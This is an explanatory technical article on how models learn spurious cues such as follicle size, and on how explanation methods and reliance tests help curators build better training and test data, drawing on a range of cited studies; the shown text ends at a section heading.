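# Using model explanations to build training and test data

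## Why a dataset can teach a model the wrong feature

A classifier is a model that assigns labels to inputs, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels in a dataset as often as possible, but it doesn't specify which features of the input the model should use. People mostly photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a model can label most of these photographs correctly from the colour of the ground alone. It will then label a cow on sand as a camel.

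Explanation methods help to find such cases. An explanation here means any output of a method that shows which parts, concepts or internal features of a model or an input drive a prediction, such as a heatmap over a photograph. People who build datasets can use explanations to decide whether to collect more photographs of cows on sand, edit the photographs they already have, or build a test set of only animals in unusual places.

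Researchers study this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these names pursue the same goal but each mostly cite only their own work.

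### The follicle images

A follicle is the small sac in an ovary that holds an immature egg cell. To test whether a chemical harms reproduction, toxicologists compare follicle counts in the female offspring of treated and untreated rats, counting "primordial" and "growing" follicles separately. The counting is slow and requires highly trained people. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,507 microscope images to train a model to do it. The images contain a misleading correlation that makes a good worked example because nobody put it there deliberately.

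Biologists distinguish primordial from growing follicles by the granulosa cells, which surround the egg cell. A primordial follicle has a single flattened layer of these cells, and a growing follicle has at least one more layer. Size is not a criterion, but follicles get bigger as they develop, so size correlates with the label in the images.

| | Small | Big | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 (51.5%) | 155 (10.3%) | 931 |
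| Growing | 117 (7.8%) | 459 (30.5%) | 576 |
| Total | 893 | 614 | 1,507 |

Take a rule that ignores the cells altogether and calls every small follicle primordial and every big one growing. It is right on 776 + 459 = 1,235 images, or 82%. (Answering "primordial" every time would get 62%.)

A *semantic feature* is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "the follicle is big" or "there are two layers of granulosa cells". The layer count is also a *task feature*, because it is a valid reason for the label in this task. Size is a *spurious cue*, because it predicts the label in this dataset but is not a valid reason for it. A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the cue, so this table has four groups, one for each combination of stage and size.

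Groups give a better way to keep score. Write *n*<sub>g</sub> for the number of images in group *g*, *N* for the total, and Acc(*g*) for the share of group *g* that a model labels correctly. Then:

- overall accuracy = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*) · Acc(*g*)
- average group accuracy = ¼ · Σ Acc(*g*)
- worst-group accuracy = the smallest of the four Acc(*g*)

The size rule is right on every small primordial follicle and every big growing follicle, and wrong on all the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.515 + 0.305 = 0.82. If the four groups count equally, its accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%, the same as random guessing. Its worst-group accuracy is zero. These figures assume a fixed line between "small" and "big". But size is continuous, and Delzer and Bender note that many of the images lie close to the threshold, so some follicles could just as well belong to the neighbouring group.

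### Why training settles on the cue

Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a small, older type of image network, on 80% of the follicle images. On the test images it reached 84.5% overall accuracy, 72.5% average group accuracy and 48.1% worst-group accuracy. Anyone who saw only the 84.5% could not distinguish this network from the size rule, which is nearly as accurate but uses no information about the cells. The 48.1% suggests that the network is not simply applying the size rule, whose worst-group accuracy would be zero, but a network that used a slightly different cutoff between small and big would also score above zero.

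These figures are imprecise. Bender and colleagues report 65.9% average group accuracy for an uncorrected model on the same dataset, nearly seven points lower than Delzer and Bender's figure. Delzer and Bender held out only a tenth of the images for testing, so the two small groups have few test images, and a single image changes its group's accuracy by several points.

A network can learn to rely on size even when the cells are visible, because standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss measures how far an output is from the correct label. This average equals Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*) · *L*<sub>g</sub>, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples in group *g*, *N* is the total number of examples, and *L*<sub>g</sub> is the mean loss in group *g*. The two groups in which size gives the right answer carry 82% of the weight. A network that starts to use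 size improves on all of those images at once, and only the remaining 18% give it a reason to learn another feature. It can also reduce the loss on that 18% by memorising the individual images.

Delzer and Bender found a case of memorising in a network trained on synthetic images of small squares on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in 98% of the training images the background's brightness also matches the label. The network classified all 800 training images correctly, including the 16 exceptions, and 97.5% of the validation images, because these had the same skew. On test images with groups of equal size, it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% on the worst group. The usual safeguard of checking a model on held-back data therefore does not catch this kind of failure when those data come from the same source as the training data.

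How easily a network can pick up the cue also seems to matter. Delzer and Bender trained the same kind of network to recognise blond hair in portraits, with the person's sex as an equally strong cue, and worst-group accuracy fell only to 38.2%. They attribute the difference to simplicity bias, networks' tendency to prefer the simpler of two useful features. Recognising a person's sex from a face is more complicated than detecting background brightness. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

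### Correlation, reliance and error

We need separate evidence for three claims before concluding from the table of follicles that a model trained on it has learned something wrong. The claims are that size correlates with the label in the data, that the model relies on size, and that relying on size is wrong for the task.

Counting is enough to establish the correlation between follicle size and growth, and it takes little computation and no model. Growing follicles make up 38% of the dataset but 75% of the big follicles. The odds ratio, a standard measure of association, is (776 × 459) / (155 × 117) ≈ 19.6, so the odds of "growing" are about twenty times as high for a big follicle as for a small one.

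Counting cannot identify which features are bad. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as any pair of a label *y* and an attribute *a* for which P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*). The number of granulosa layers also satisfies that definition, and more strongly than size does, because it determines the label. (Their method has an optional filter that drops a feature as definitional if it is present in too large a share of a class.) The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) instead requires that the attribute be "non-predictive" of the label, presumably meaning outside the dataset at hand. That requirement excludes the layer count, but a table of counts from the dataset cannot show whether an attribute meets it.

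A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. Ravuru and Srivastava show that a feature can correlate with a label without a model relying on it. They worked with MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a classifier relied on a feature, they had a language model edit the feature out of sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten candidate features, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same pairs. RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction-associated features that BERT used. On movie-review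 sentiment, the method found correlated features but no reliance on any of them, and retraining to remove them did not help.

BERT and RoBERTa are small language models from around 2019, so the counts of nine and six are weak evidence about current large models. But the same reasoning applies to models of any size. A curator who rebalanced a dataset for every correlated feature would do much of that work for features the model ignores.

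For the follicles, the gap between groups is only indirect evidence that the model relies on size, because big primordial follicles are rare in the training data and might be hard to classify for some other reason. More direct evidence comes from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023), the work that first found the problem. The researchers began with a follicle detector that had high test accuracy. Heatmaps of its decisions did not match a pathologist's strategy, but they did not show what the detector was using instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on masked images of single follicles and generated *counterfactual examples* for it, which are ideally copies of an input edited so that one feature changes and, as far as possible, nothing else does. The edits that changed the classifier's answer from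 "primordial" to "growing" made the follicle bigger. The 2025 paper reports the same result for a later classifier, but supports it with illustrative images rather than a count.

Calling the reliance *wrong* is a judgement about the task. Bell and Wang (2024) read 65 papers in the first round of their analysis for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and found that very few used a formal causal definition of "spurious". In those papers, researchers objected to a correlation on one of four grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it was harmful. Bell and Wang also point out that a non-causal correlation can still be useful. Someone with only a light meter could predict the height of the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, because both depend on the phase of the moon, even though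 neither affects the other.

Follicle size is a somewhat similar case, since it is irrelevant to the biological definition. Size does change as follicles develop in living animals, so the cue may well work on images from other rats. But it is the wrong feature for this application. If a chemical made follicles swell without adding a layer of cells, a model that relied on size would count more growing follicles in the treated animals, and the laboratory would draw a false conclusion about the chemical.

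*Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark for this problem, uses a more lenient standard. It acknowledges that people also use context, and treats a cue as harmful when it is enough on its own to trigger a label in the object's absence. A network that used size as one hint among several might pass this standard, while the size rule would fail. No statistic can decide between the two standards, so someone who knows the task has to choose one and should explain why.

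### What "diverse" can mean

The remedy usually proposed is more diverse data. This can mean at least three things, and only one of them reliably addresses the problem.

Variety in a dataset can mean surface variety, such as other wordings of the same sentence or other pixels for the same scene. Bender and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 by using a generative image model to produce random variations of the training images, without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. Average group accuracy stayed at 65.9% on the follicle dataset, did not change on two of the other four datasets, and rose by about 4 and 12 points on the remaining two.

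Diversity in a dataset can mean varied topics or sources, such as sentences about more subjects or tissue from more laboratories. This variety is useful for other reasons, but it may not stop a model from learning the wrong feature. If follicles grow as they mature in every laboratory's rats, images from ten laboratories will have roughly the same skew as images from one, and a model trained on ten times as many images will still do well by relying on follicle size.

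It can also mean varied values of the features that drive the model, which here means more big primordial follicles and more small growing ones. Having some of each is not enough, because the size rule still gets 82% even though all four combinations of size and follicle type already occur in the dataset. The dataset's *feature coverage*, the share of a chosen list of features that appears in it, is therefore already complete if the list consists of these four combinations.

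Dataset builders often don't say which of these they mean. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Two of the datasets claimed diverse weather, one with nine categories and the other with three. Some curators expected a large dataset to be diverse because of its size. The survey covers publications only up to September 2022, so it describes older practice, but its warning about evaluation still applies. For 48.5% of the datasets, the evidence included how well a newly proposed model performed on them, and performance can rise because the model has found a shortcut. For example, an early visual question-answering dataset, from 2015, was meant to contain diverse questions about images, but a model could do well on those that began "Do you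 see a ..." by answering "yes" without looking at the image.

Zhao and colleagues recommend treating diversity like any abstract quantity in the social sciences, by defining it, choosing an indicator, and checking that the indicator is consistent and measures the right thing. For the follicles, the property could be "size varies independently of stage" and the indicator could be the odds ratio, which is 19.6 now and would be 1 in a dataset that had the property. To check consistency, a second person could measure the follicles again and see whether they fall into the same groups. Some might not, because many lie near the threshold. Other people can test a claim of diversity stated this way, and the claim bears on what the model will learn.

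In practice, researchers repeat a series of steps. They first extract candidate features from the data or from inside the model, for instance using a *sparse autoencoder* (a network trained to represent a model's internal activations with a few features from a large learned dictionary). They test whether the model relies on each candidate by changing it and observing the output, and someone who knows the task decides which of the confirmed features are spurious cues. They can then drop or reweight examples, collect missing ones, or make new ones. Bender and colleagues make new ones in *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, where a teacher checks edited images and those that fooled the model go into the training set with their correct labels. Finally, researchers retrain the model and test it again, group by group, since it may now rely on a different spurious cue.

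## Extracting the features a model may be using

Before anyone can test whether a model relies on a feature, they need a list of features worth testing. For the follicles, a few edited images were enough to suggest size. A photograph collection with a thousand classes contains far more possible cues than a person could think of in advance, so researchers try to get the list from the model. They can look at which parts of an input affect the output, at the activations inside the model, or at the weights that training has produced. (A language model can also guess at likely cues, and counterfactual explainers edit an input until the prediction changes.)

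All these methods return candidates only, and the model may not rely on every one of them.

### Heatmaps and word scores

An attribution method takes a model, one input and one class, and gives each pixel or word a number for its contribution to the model's score for that class. The numbers form a heatmap when drawn over a photograph. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel. Gradients are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

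Researchers can also remove part of the image and measure what happens to the output. The trouble is that they usually have to put something in its place, and a model may react to a grey square because grey squares are unusual, whatever was underneath. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid this by using a type of network that cuts an image into 196 patches and processes them as a sequence. Such a network can run with a patch missing. They define the influence of patch *k* as

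Δ<sub>k</sub> = *ŷ* − *ŷ*<sub>−k</sub>

where *ŷ* is the model's confidence in the correct class and *ŷ*<sub>−k</sub> is its confidence without patch *k*. They then take the average influence of the patches outside a box around the object and divide it by the average influence of those inside. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. A variant compares the largest influence in each region, which is better at catching a small but decisive item such as a watermark.

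Someone has to draw the boxes, and the ratio counts anything inside a box as legitimate, so it would miss a cue such as follicle size. Removing one patch at a time may also understate a large cue. If grass covers thirty patches, twenty-nine remain after each removal, and the model's confidence may barely change.

A heatmap explains a single prediction, and nobody can inspect one for every image in a large dataset. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) computed heatmaps for many images of a class, shrank them to a common size and grouped similar ones automatically, so that a person only had to look at a few from each group. Their best-known example is a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection from the 2000s. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in some horse pictures and, in others, a copyright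 tag near the bottom edge that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. Neural networks have since replaced this kind of classifier, but the procedure works with any model that yields heatmaps.

The output is a set of clusters, and a person still has to name the feature behind each. Clustering helps most with a cue that appears in the same place in many images, as the tag did. If the cue moves around the frame, the heatmaps have little in common pixel by pixel. Some cues have no location of their own. Heat on a follicle, for example, could mean that the model uses the follicle's size or its cell layers.

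In text, the same word recurs across a dataset, so researchers can average its scores instead of clustering maps. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this for sentiment classifiers built on BERT. BERT collects information about a sentence in one summary position, and attention scores measure how much each word feeds into it. For every word *t*, Wang and colleagues averaged these scores over the dataset, weighted them by the model's confidence and normalised them to get *I*<sub>t</sub>. Rare words sometimes came out on top by accident, so they ranked words by

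log *I*<sub>t</sub> − λ / log(1 + *c*<sub>t</sub>)

where *c*<sub>t</sub> is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty for rarity.

The top of such a list mixes task features like "terrific" with possible cues like "Spielberg". To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the same model on a second dataset, rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and looked for words that scored much higher in one dataset than in the other. "Great" should matter in any kind of review, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. This comparison can also pick out words like "delicious", which matter only in some reviews but are good reasons to call a review positive. So they also replaced each suspect word with synonyms and measured how much accuracy changed, on the theory that a model that uses a word's meaning will treat its synonyms alike. Three annotators then judged whether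 each word on the list determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top fifty words that they confirmed as shortcuts.

| | Attention alone | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, nearly all the improvement came from the synonym check, and two thirds of the final list were still false leads. The synonym check can also produce ungrammatical sentences. One published example turns "keep bread I made fresh" into "keep loaf I made fresh", and the model may be reacting to the odd sentence. Comparing datasets can't expose a cue that works equally well in both, since it looks like a genuine feature. The method did better on a task with a known answer, which used biographies of surgeons and physicians that earlier researchers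 had skewed by gender. Its top fifty words included nine of the twelve gendered words on a list drawn up beforehand.

### Directions for concepts that someone has named

A heatmap shows a location, and a person has to guess which property of that location matters. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2018) instead starts from a named property, using a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

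To test for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations *a*(*x*) at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept on input *x* is

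*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*<sub>k</sub>(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *h*<sub>k</sub> is the part of the network that turns those activations into a score for class *k*. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which *S*(*x*) is positive, and researchers compare it with the scores they get from meaningless vectors built out of random pictures. Because it counts only signs, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets the maximum score.

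The output is one number for each concept the researcher supplied, so it can't reveal a concept she didn't list. She also has to choose the examples carefully. If she chose big follicles at random to define "big", three quarters of them would be growing follicles, and the vector would partly encode the stage. To prevent this, she would have to include each stage equally often among the big and the small follicles, which means she would already have to suspect the confusion she was looking for.

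### Neurons that people have labelled

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) takes its candidate features from a trained network and uses people only to label them. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to the input, because neurons in such networks more often respond to something a person can recognise.

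The last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class. The importance of neuron *j* for class *i* is the neuron's average activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight that connects the neuron to the class. This product is the neuron's average contribution to the class score. An earlier method selected neurons associated with the network's mistakes, so it missed any cue that gives the right answer throughout the dataset.

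Crowdworkers reviewed the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes. For each neuron, they saw the five images that activated it most strongly, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. Five workers then judged whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 combinations of class and neuron to be spurious, and these came from 93 classes. All five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

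Five images are a small sample for labelling a neuron, so Singla and Feizi checked the labels. For each spurious neuron, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and asked new workers whether the heatmaps for the top five and bottom five showed the same thing. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers agreed that they did. The labels therefore hold for many more images than anyone had looked at, and the activations can be used to rank a class's images by how strongly they show a cue. Singla and Feizi also added mild noise to the highlighted regions and tested an ordinary ResNet-50, which was not the network whose neurons had been labelled. On pictures of drakes, noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise on regions of the bird itself.

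Five neurons per class are probably too few. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, which suggests that there are many more at lower ranks. They also warn that the method may miss cues such as a person's gender or race, because no region of a heatmap corresponds to them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, especially in language models, and then no short label fits it. A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding features that may be easier to label. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the activation vector *h* at one layer, for every word. They then train a small second network to rewrite each *h* as a much longer vector *z*, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and to rebuild *h* from it:

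- encoder: *z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>e</sub>)
- decoder: *ĥ* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>d</sub>
- loss: ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |*z*<sub>j</sub>|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding *h*, the second penalises activity in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of *W*<sub>d</sub> have a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking *z* and enlarging the columns. Each column is one feature in the dictionary, and *z*<sub>j</sub> measures how active feature *j* is on a given word. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of *z*.

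A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so language models usually describe them. Researchers show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask for a short description. To check the description, they give a model the description without the passages, ask it to predict how active the feature will be on new text, and compare the predictions with the real values. A curator can then count how often each described feature is active in the examples of each label.

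A description of a feature based on its strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones, which are more common. An active feature shows that the information is present at that layer, but doesn't prove that the output depends on it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that the concepts an autoencoder recovers also depend on the data used to train it. The paper describes a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues on a feature associated with refusing requests. The feature came from activations on text in chat format, and it did not generalise when the same model read ordinary web text. Features extracted from general web text may therefore be the wrong ones for auditing a collection of medical notes or chat transcripts.

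Lee and colleagues describe another problem with skewed datasets. In the training data of a hypothetical translation system, every doctor is male and there are no other men. One neuron is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. It could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data aren't enough to tell which, although only one of these would make the system biased. The follicle images are not quite so extreme, but a feature that is active on growing follicles could still track either the cell layers or the size. In both cases, the images that activate it most would mostly show big growing follicles. To tell which it tracks, the curator would need to look at its activity on the few big primordial follicles.

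### Weights after fine-tuning

Developers build many classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained model on their own dataset. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that looks for cues in the weights that fine-tuning produces. BEE needs a pretrained model *M*, such as CLIP, that turns images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a forest lands near the word "forest".

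1. Give each class *k* a weight vector *w*<sub>k</sub>, and set it to *M*(name of the class).
2. Train these vectors to classify the dataset. They drift away from the class names towards whatever separates the classes in these images.
3. Generate captions for the images, extract keywords, and use a language model and a dictionary to discard those that refer to a class.
4. Score each remaining concept *c* for class *k* as *w*<sub>k</sub> · *M*(*c*) − min<sub>k′</sub> *w*<sub>k′</sub> · *M*(*c*), which is high if the concept lies close to this class and far from at least one other.
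5. Keep the concepts above a cutoff, which the method places where the curve of sorted scores bends most.

The result is a list of named cues for each class, and producing it doesn't require any images that the classifier gets wrong. On ImageNet, the cues for the class "fire truck" included "firemen". To test this cue, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The fine-tuned CLIP model recognised the bird in all of the plain pictures but in only 5.3% of those with firemen. It classified 93.4% of the pictures with firemen as "fire truck", though they contained no truck. Other ImageNet networks also did worse when firemen were present. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. The results for these other networks are weaker evidence for this cue, because they give only the share of correct answers, and the clutter added by the firemen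 could also have lowered accuracy.

The score in step 4 uses the final weights without subtracting the starting ones, so it doesn't separate associations learned from the dataset from those CLIP already had. For example, "firemen" was presumably close to "fire truck" in CLIP before any fine-tuning. Păduraru and colleagues think most of the cues come from the dataset, since the cues also affect networks trained without CLIP, but they call a formal separation an open problem. The distinction matters to a curator because changing the dataset may do little about an association that came with the pretrained model.

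There is some evidence that BEE's lists contain the right concepts. The researchers removed every counterexample from Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background predicts the type of bird, and trained classifiers with a penalty for favouring particular concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with randomly chosen concepts and 57.9% with BEE's concepts. The same experiment on portraits, with hair colour as the label and sex as the cue, showed almost no difference (9.6% against 10.4%).

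BEE can only find features that the captions mention. A captioning model will write "a bird on a log" but is unlikely to mention that the background is slightly blurred.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

Explanations turned up something unexpected with the copyright tag and the firemen. These examples can't be used to measure how often the same methods miss a cue, because nobody has a complete list of the cues in ImageNet or PASCAL VOC. To measure that, researchers have to plant the cues themselves.

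Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did so with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, using three artifacts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, where the task is to estimate bone age, they put the tag on all images of children before puberty. They then measured a model's reliance on an artifact directly, by adding the artifact to images that the model had not assigned to the matching class and counting how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a model as spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

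They tested four heatmap methods, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training examples by how much each affects a given prediction. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the artifact, using a standard measure of visual similarity. They counted scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for images with a tag, as ranges across the four heatmap methods.

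| | Model that relies on the tag | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when the model uses it (first column), but they also highlight it when the model ignores it. With the plain gradient on dog photographs, the clean model's maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's (0.71). A curator who saw heat on a tag could not conclude much from it, and might spend time removing tags that had no effect.

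TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes if the user supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur even when the user supplied it. If the user started from a test image that contained the artifact, influence functions placed more training images with that artifact near the top of their ranking when the model relied on it. This held for all three artifacts.

To test the case where the user doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of spurious and clean models on images without any artifact. TCAV's rankings of ordinary concepts were statistically indistinguishable between the two models. The heatmaps did differ in the tag experiments, where the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two clean models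 differ from each other. In practice, a developer also has no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been told about possible spurious signals and others had not. These are the median ratings:

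| | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to reject the spurious model, and that only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. This is a fair conclusion, although their table is slightly more favorable to explanations. Uninformed participants rated the spurious model 4 without explanations and 3 with any type of explanation, so the explanations raised some doubt. With influence functions, however, participants were just as doubtful about the clean model.

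Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They show that heatmaps of pure noise score almost as well on them as ideal ones (0.965 against 1.0 for matching a known artifact). For their own test, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models for each planted artifact, using simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

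All the explanation methods beat that. On one set of shapes, accuracy was 72% to 83% for heatmaps, 80% to 89% for influential training examples and 71% to 74% for concepts. On the other set, accuracy for heatmaps was 99% to 100%. It was that high even for images that had no artifact and belonged to a class unconnected with it, even though Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person.

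The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information about the cue, while Adebayo and colleagues show that people can't extract it. The classifier in the reply learned from labelled explanations of models with that very artifact, an advantage no curator has. To train such a classifier, a person must already know the cue and be able to plant it. Its near-perfect score on unrelated images may also mean that it recognises some general trace of training on altered data, rather than reliance on the artifact in particular.

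Both studies are from 2022 and used image networks that were small or already several years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Their main lesson for dataset work probably still holds, because it concerns what the user has to supply, which is the concept for TCAV and an image containing the artifact for influence functions. Methods that generate their own list of names, like BEE, require less from the user, but the list is incomplete. Of the planted artifacts, BEE might well name a tag or stripes if the captions mentioned them, but it would probably miss the blur.

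### Whether explanations help the people who build models

Even a correct explanation helps only if the developer draws the right conclusion from it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave two tasks to 43 people with some machine-learning experience. In one, participants chose which of two detectors of trains and buses was better for a given image. One of the detectors had learned from wrongly labelled data and actually responded to cars. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a detector's answer. Some participants saw no explanations, and others saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, from GradCAM (another common method) or from an "oracle", which were artificial heatmaps that the researchers drew by simple rules to point to the right answer. Participants saw the heatmaps either only while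 they studied examples or during the test as well.

People chose the better detector 67.8% of the time without explanations, 75.6% with the oracle's heatmaps available throughout, and 48.9% with SmoothGrad's. No difference in either task was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study had only about six people in each condition, so it could not have detected a modest benefit, and the 95% margins are around ten percentage points either way. It also didn't involve spurious cues. So it is weak evidence that heatmaps are useless. But the researchers found no clear gain even with the oracle, which they had designed to be as helpful as a heatmap could be.

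The participants' own descriptions of the models are more informative. Five of the twelve people with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one detector mistook cars for buses, compared with one of the six who had no explanations, so the heatmaps drew attention to a real fault. The effect was reversed in the blurring task, where blurring never changed the detector's answer if it had found no vehicle in the original image. Five of the six people without explanations noticed this, but only three of the 24 with real heatmaps did. One participant with GradCAM heatmaps concluded instead that the model was looking for streaks of similar colour. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a heatmap for every image concentrated on interpreting each one and attended less to the pattern across images.

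## Testing whether the model relies on a feature

A curator with a list of candidate features still needs to know which of them affect the model's output. Comparing the model's outputs on examples that have a feature with its outputs on examples that lack it doesn't show this, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers roughly as a person would and which developers use in training. Suppose that the answers with a negative tone in some dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores tone will still score the negative answers lower on average, so tone will seem to have a large effect, even if the curator collects more data of the same kind.

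The MNLI test from the first section avoids this problem by editing the feature itself. It is one step of UNMASK, a procedure for text classifiers that starts with proposing cues and ends with retraining the model. Ravuru and Srivastava released UNMASK in August 2026.

### Proposing and filtering cues

Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, with the three labels equally common, and showed them to GPT-4o in small batches without the labels. They asked it for superficial patterns that recur across pairs and aren't essential to the task. For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The rule for "negation in the second sentence", for example, checks for any of 21 words such as "not", "never" and "doesn't". Rules take little compute to run on a whole dataset and always give the same answer for the same pair.

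GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing near-duplicates left 395. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then compared each rule's results on sample pairs with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the rules whose results didn't match. After this, 301 rules remained, and merging those with similar descriptions that were true of mostly the same pairs reduced the total to 172.

The next step tests whether each rule is associated with a label. For every rule and label, the researchers counted how many pairs had both, either or neither. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least as lopsided as this one if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. To allow for this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest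 to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

*p*<sub>(k)</sub> ≤ (*k* / *m*) · 0.05

and keeps the first *k* results. On average, no more than about 5% of the results it keeps should then be false. A rule also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and it had to pass again on the 30% of pairs that the researchers had held back. From the survivors they chose ten, scoring each on the strength of the association, how much of the label's data it covered and how well it predicted the label.

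So far all of this describes the dataset, and no classifier has been involved.

### Removing the cue and measuring the shift

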